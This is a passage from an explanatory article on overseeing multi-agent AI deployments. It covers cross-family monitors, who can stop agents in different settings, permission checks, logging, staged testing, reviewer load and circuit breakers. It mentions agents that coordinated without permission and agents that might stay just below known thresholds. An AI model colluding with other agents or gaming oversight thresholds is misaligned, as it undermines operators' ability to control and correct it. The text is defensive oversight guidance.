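In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses 2026 cases in which agents that should have worked separately coordinated without permission, though it is unclear how much acting as a group worsened what the agents were already doing. Anderson recommends monitoring a group with a model different from those in it, ideally from another model family, so that the monitor is less likely to fail at the same time as the agents. The monitor also has to see the group's combined actions, because someone can divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

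### Who can stop what

The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, starts from the question of who governs the agents. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote it for the Australian government, which has not committed itself to following it. The framework describes possible controls but leaves the choice to each organisation. It distinguishes three settings:

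| Setting | Who sets the rules | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | It can pause any agent and undo actions inside its own systems |
| Several organisations share a framework | Each for its own agents, and the framework for shared systems | Each can stop its own agents, and the platform can slow or pause the shared system |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each for its own agents, plus voluntary standards | Each can stop or withdraw its own agents, but nobody can stop the whole group |

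A system can move down this table without its owner noticing. For example, if a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer connects their own agent, the company no longer governs every agent in the conversation.

### A deployment routine

An operator can combine the framework's controls with the lessons from these experiments as follows.

**1. The task may not need a group.** Running it with one agent, or with an ordinary program that calls a language model at fixed steps, tests this. If the group does no better, the extra risk isn't worth taking. If it does better, the next step is to find the system's place in the table above and list everyone outside the group who could be harmed.

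Software should enforce firm limits, including spending limits for each agent and for the whole group, and limits on requests to shared systems. Written instructions can cover matters of judgement, such as when to ask for help. An agent that delegates work to another should pass on only the permissions the task needs.

The software should check permissions whenever an agent takes an important action. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent whose owner lowers its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because the seller belongs to another organisation, the owner can't simply cancel the deal and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

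**3. Messages and actions should be traceable.** Agents should pass work to each other in forms with fixed fields, so that software can reject incomplete requests. Every running copy of an agent needs its own identity, linked to a person or organisation responsible for it. A log should record messages, actions, permissions and the source of shared files. When several organisations take part, each should sign its own records, and the shared log should reveal any later changes.

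**4. Operators should test the whole group in stages.** They should start in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then increase either the number of agents or the range of actions, one at a time, until the test matches the planned deployment. At each stage, they should introduce faults, such as an agent that stops responding, a false report, two conflicting assignments or a sudden shortage of capacity. They should move to the next stage only if the group stays within limits set beforehand. Organisations that share a system should test their agents together, because none of them can accurately simulate the others' agents.

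**5. Human reviewers need a manageable load.** If 80 agents each ask for approval five times an hour and each request takes three minutes to review, the operator needs 20 reviewers. If software handles routine requests and only 5% reach a person, one reviewer is enough. The requests that reach a person should include anything irreversible, costly or unusual. The operator should occasionally add requests known to be bad, to see whether reviewers catch them.

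**6. Operators should name the people who can stop the system, and should rehearse stopping it.** These people need the power to pause agents, withdraw the agents' access and restore an earlier state. Stopping an agent must also stop any agents it has started, and each should have a time limit in case the stop signal fails. Automatic circuit breakers can slow or pause the group when its total activity passes a threshold. Contracts with other organisations should include a period in which either side can cancel.

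The framework advises keeping the thresholds of circuit breakers on shared resources secret, so that agents can't stay just below them. *Institutional AI* instead publishes its rules in full, though it acknowledges that agents might exploit fixed thresholds. A sensible compromise is to tell agents what the rules forbid and the penalties for breaking them, but show the exact thresholds only to auditors.

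**7. Gradual changes.** An update to a shared model changes every copy at once, so a new fault could appear throughout the group. The operator should test the old and new versions together, then update a few agents first and keep the previous version ready to restore. It should also repeat the group tests when the number of agents, their tools or their partners change.

In the open setting, these steps protect the operator's own systems but can't make other people's agents safe. The operator should treat messages from unknown agents as untrusted and limit what its own agents can do in response. If a task requires more freedom, the operator should move it to a platform that can identify participants and suspend those that break the rules.
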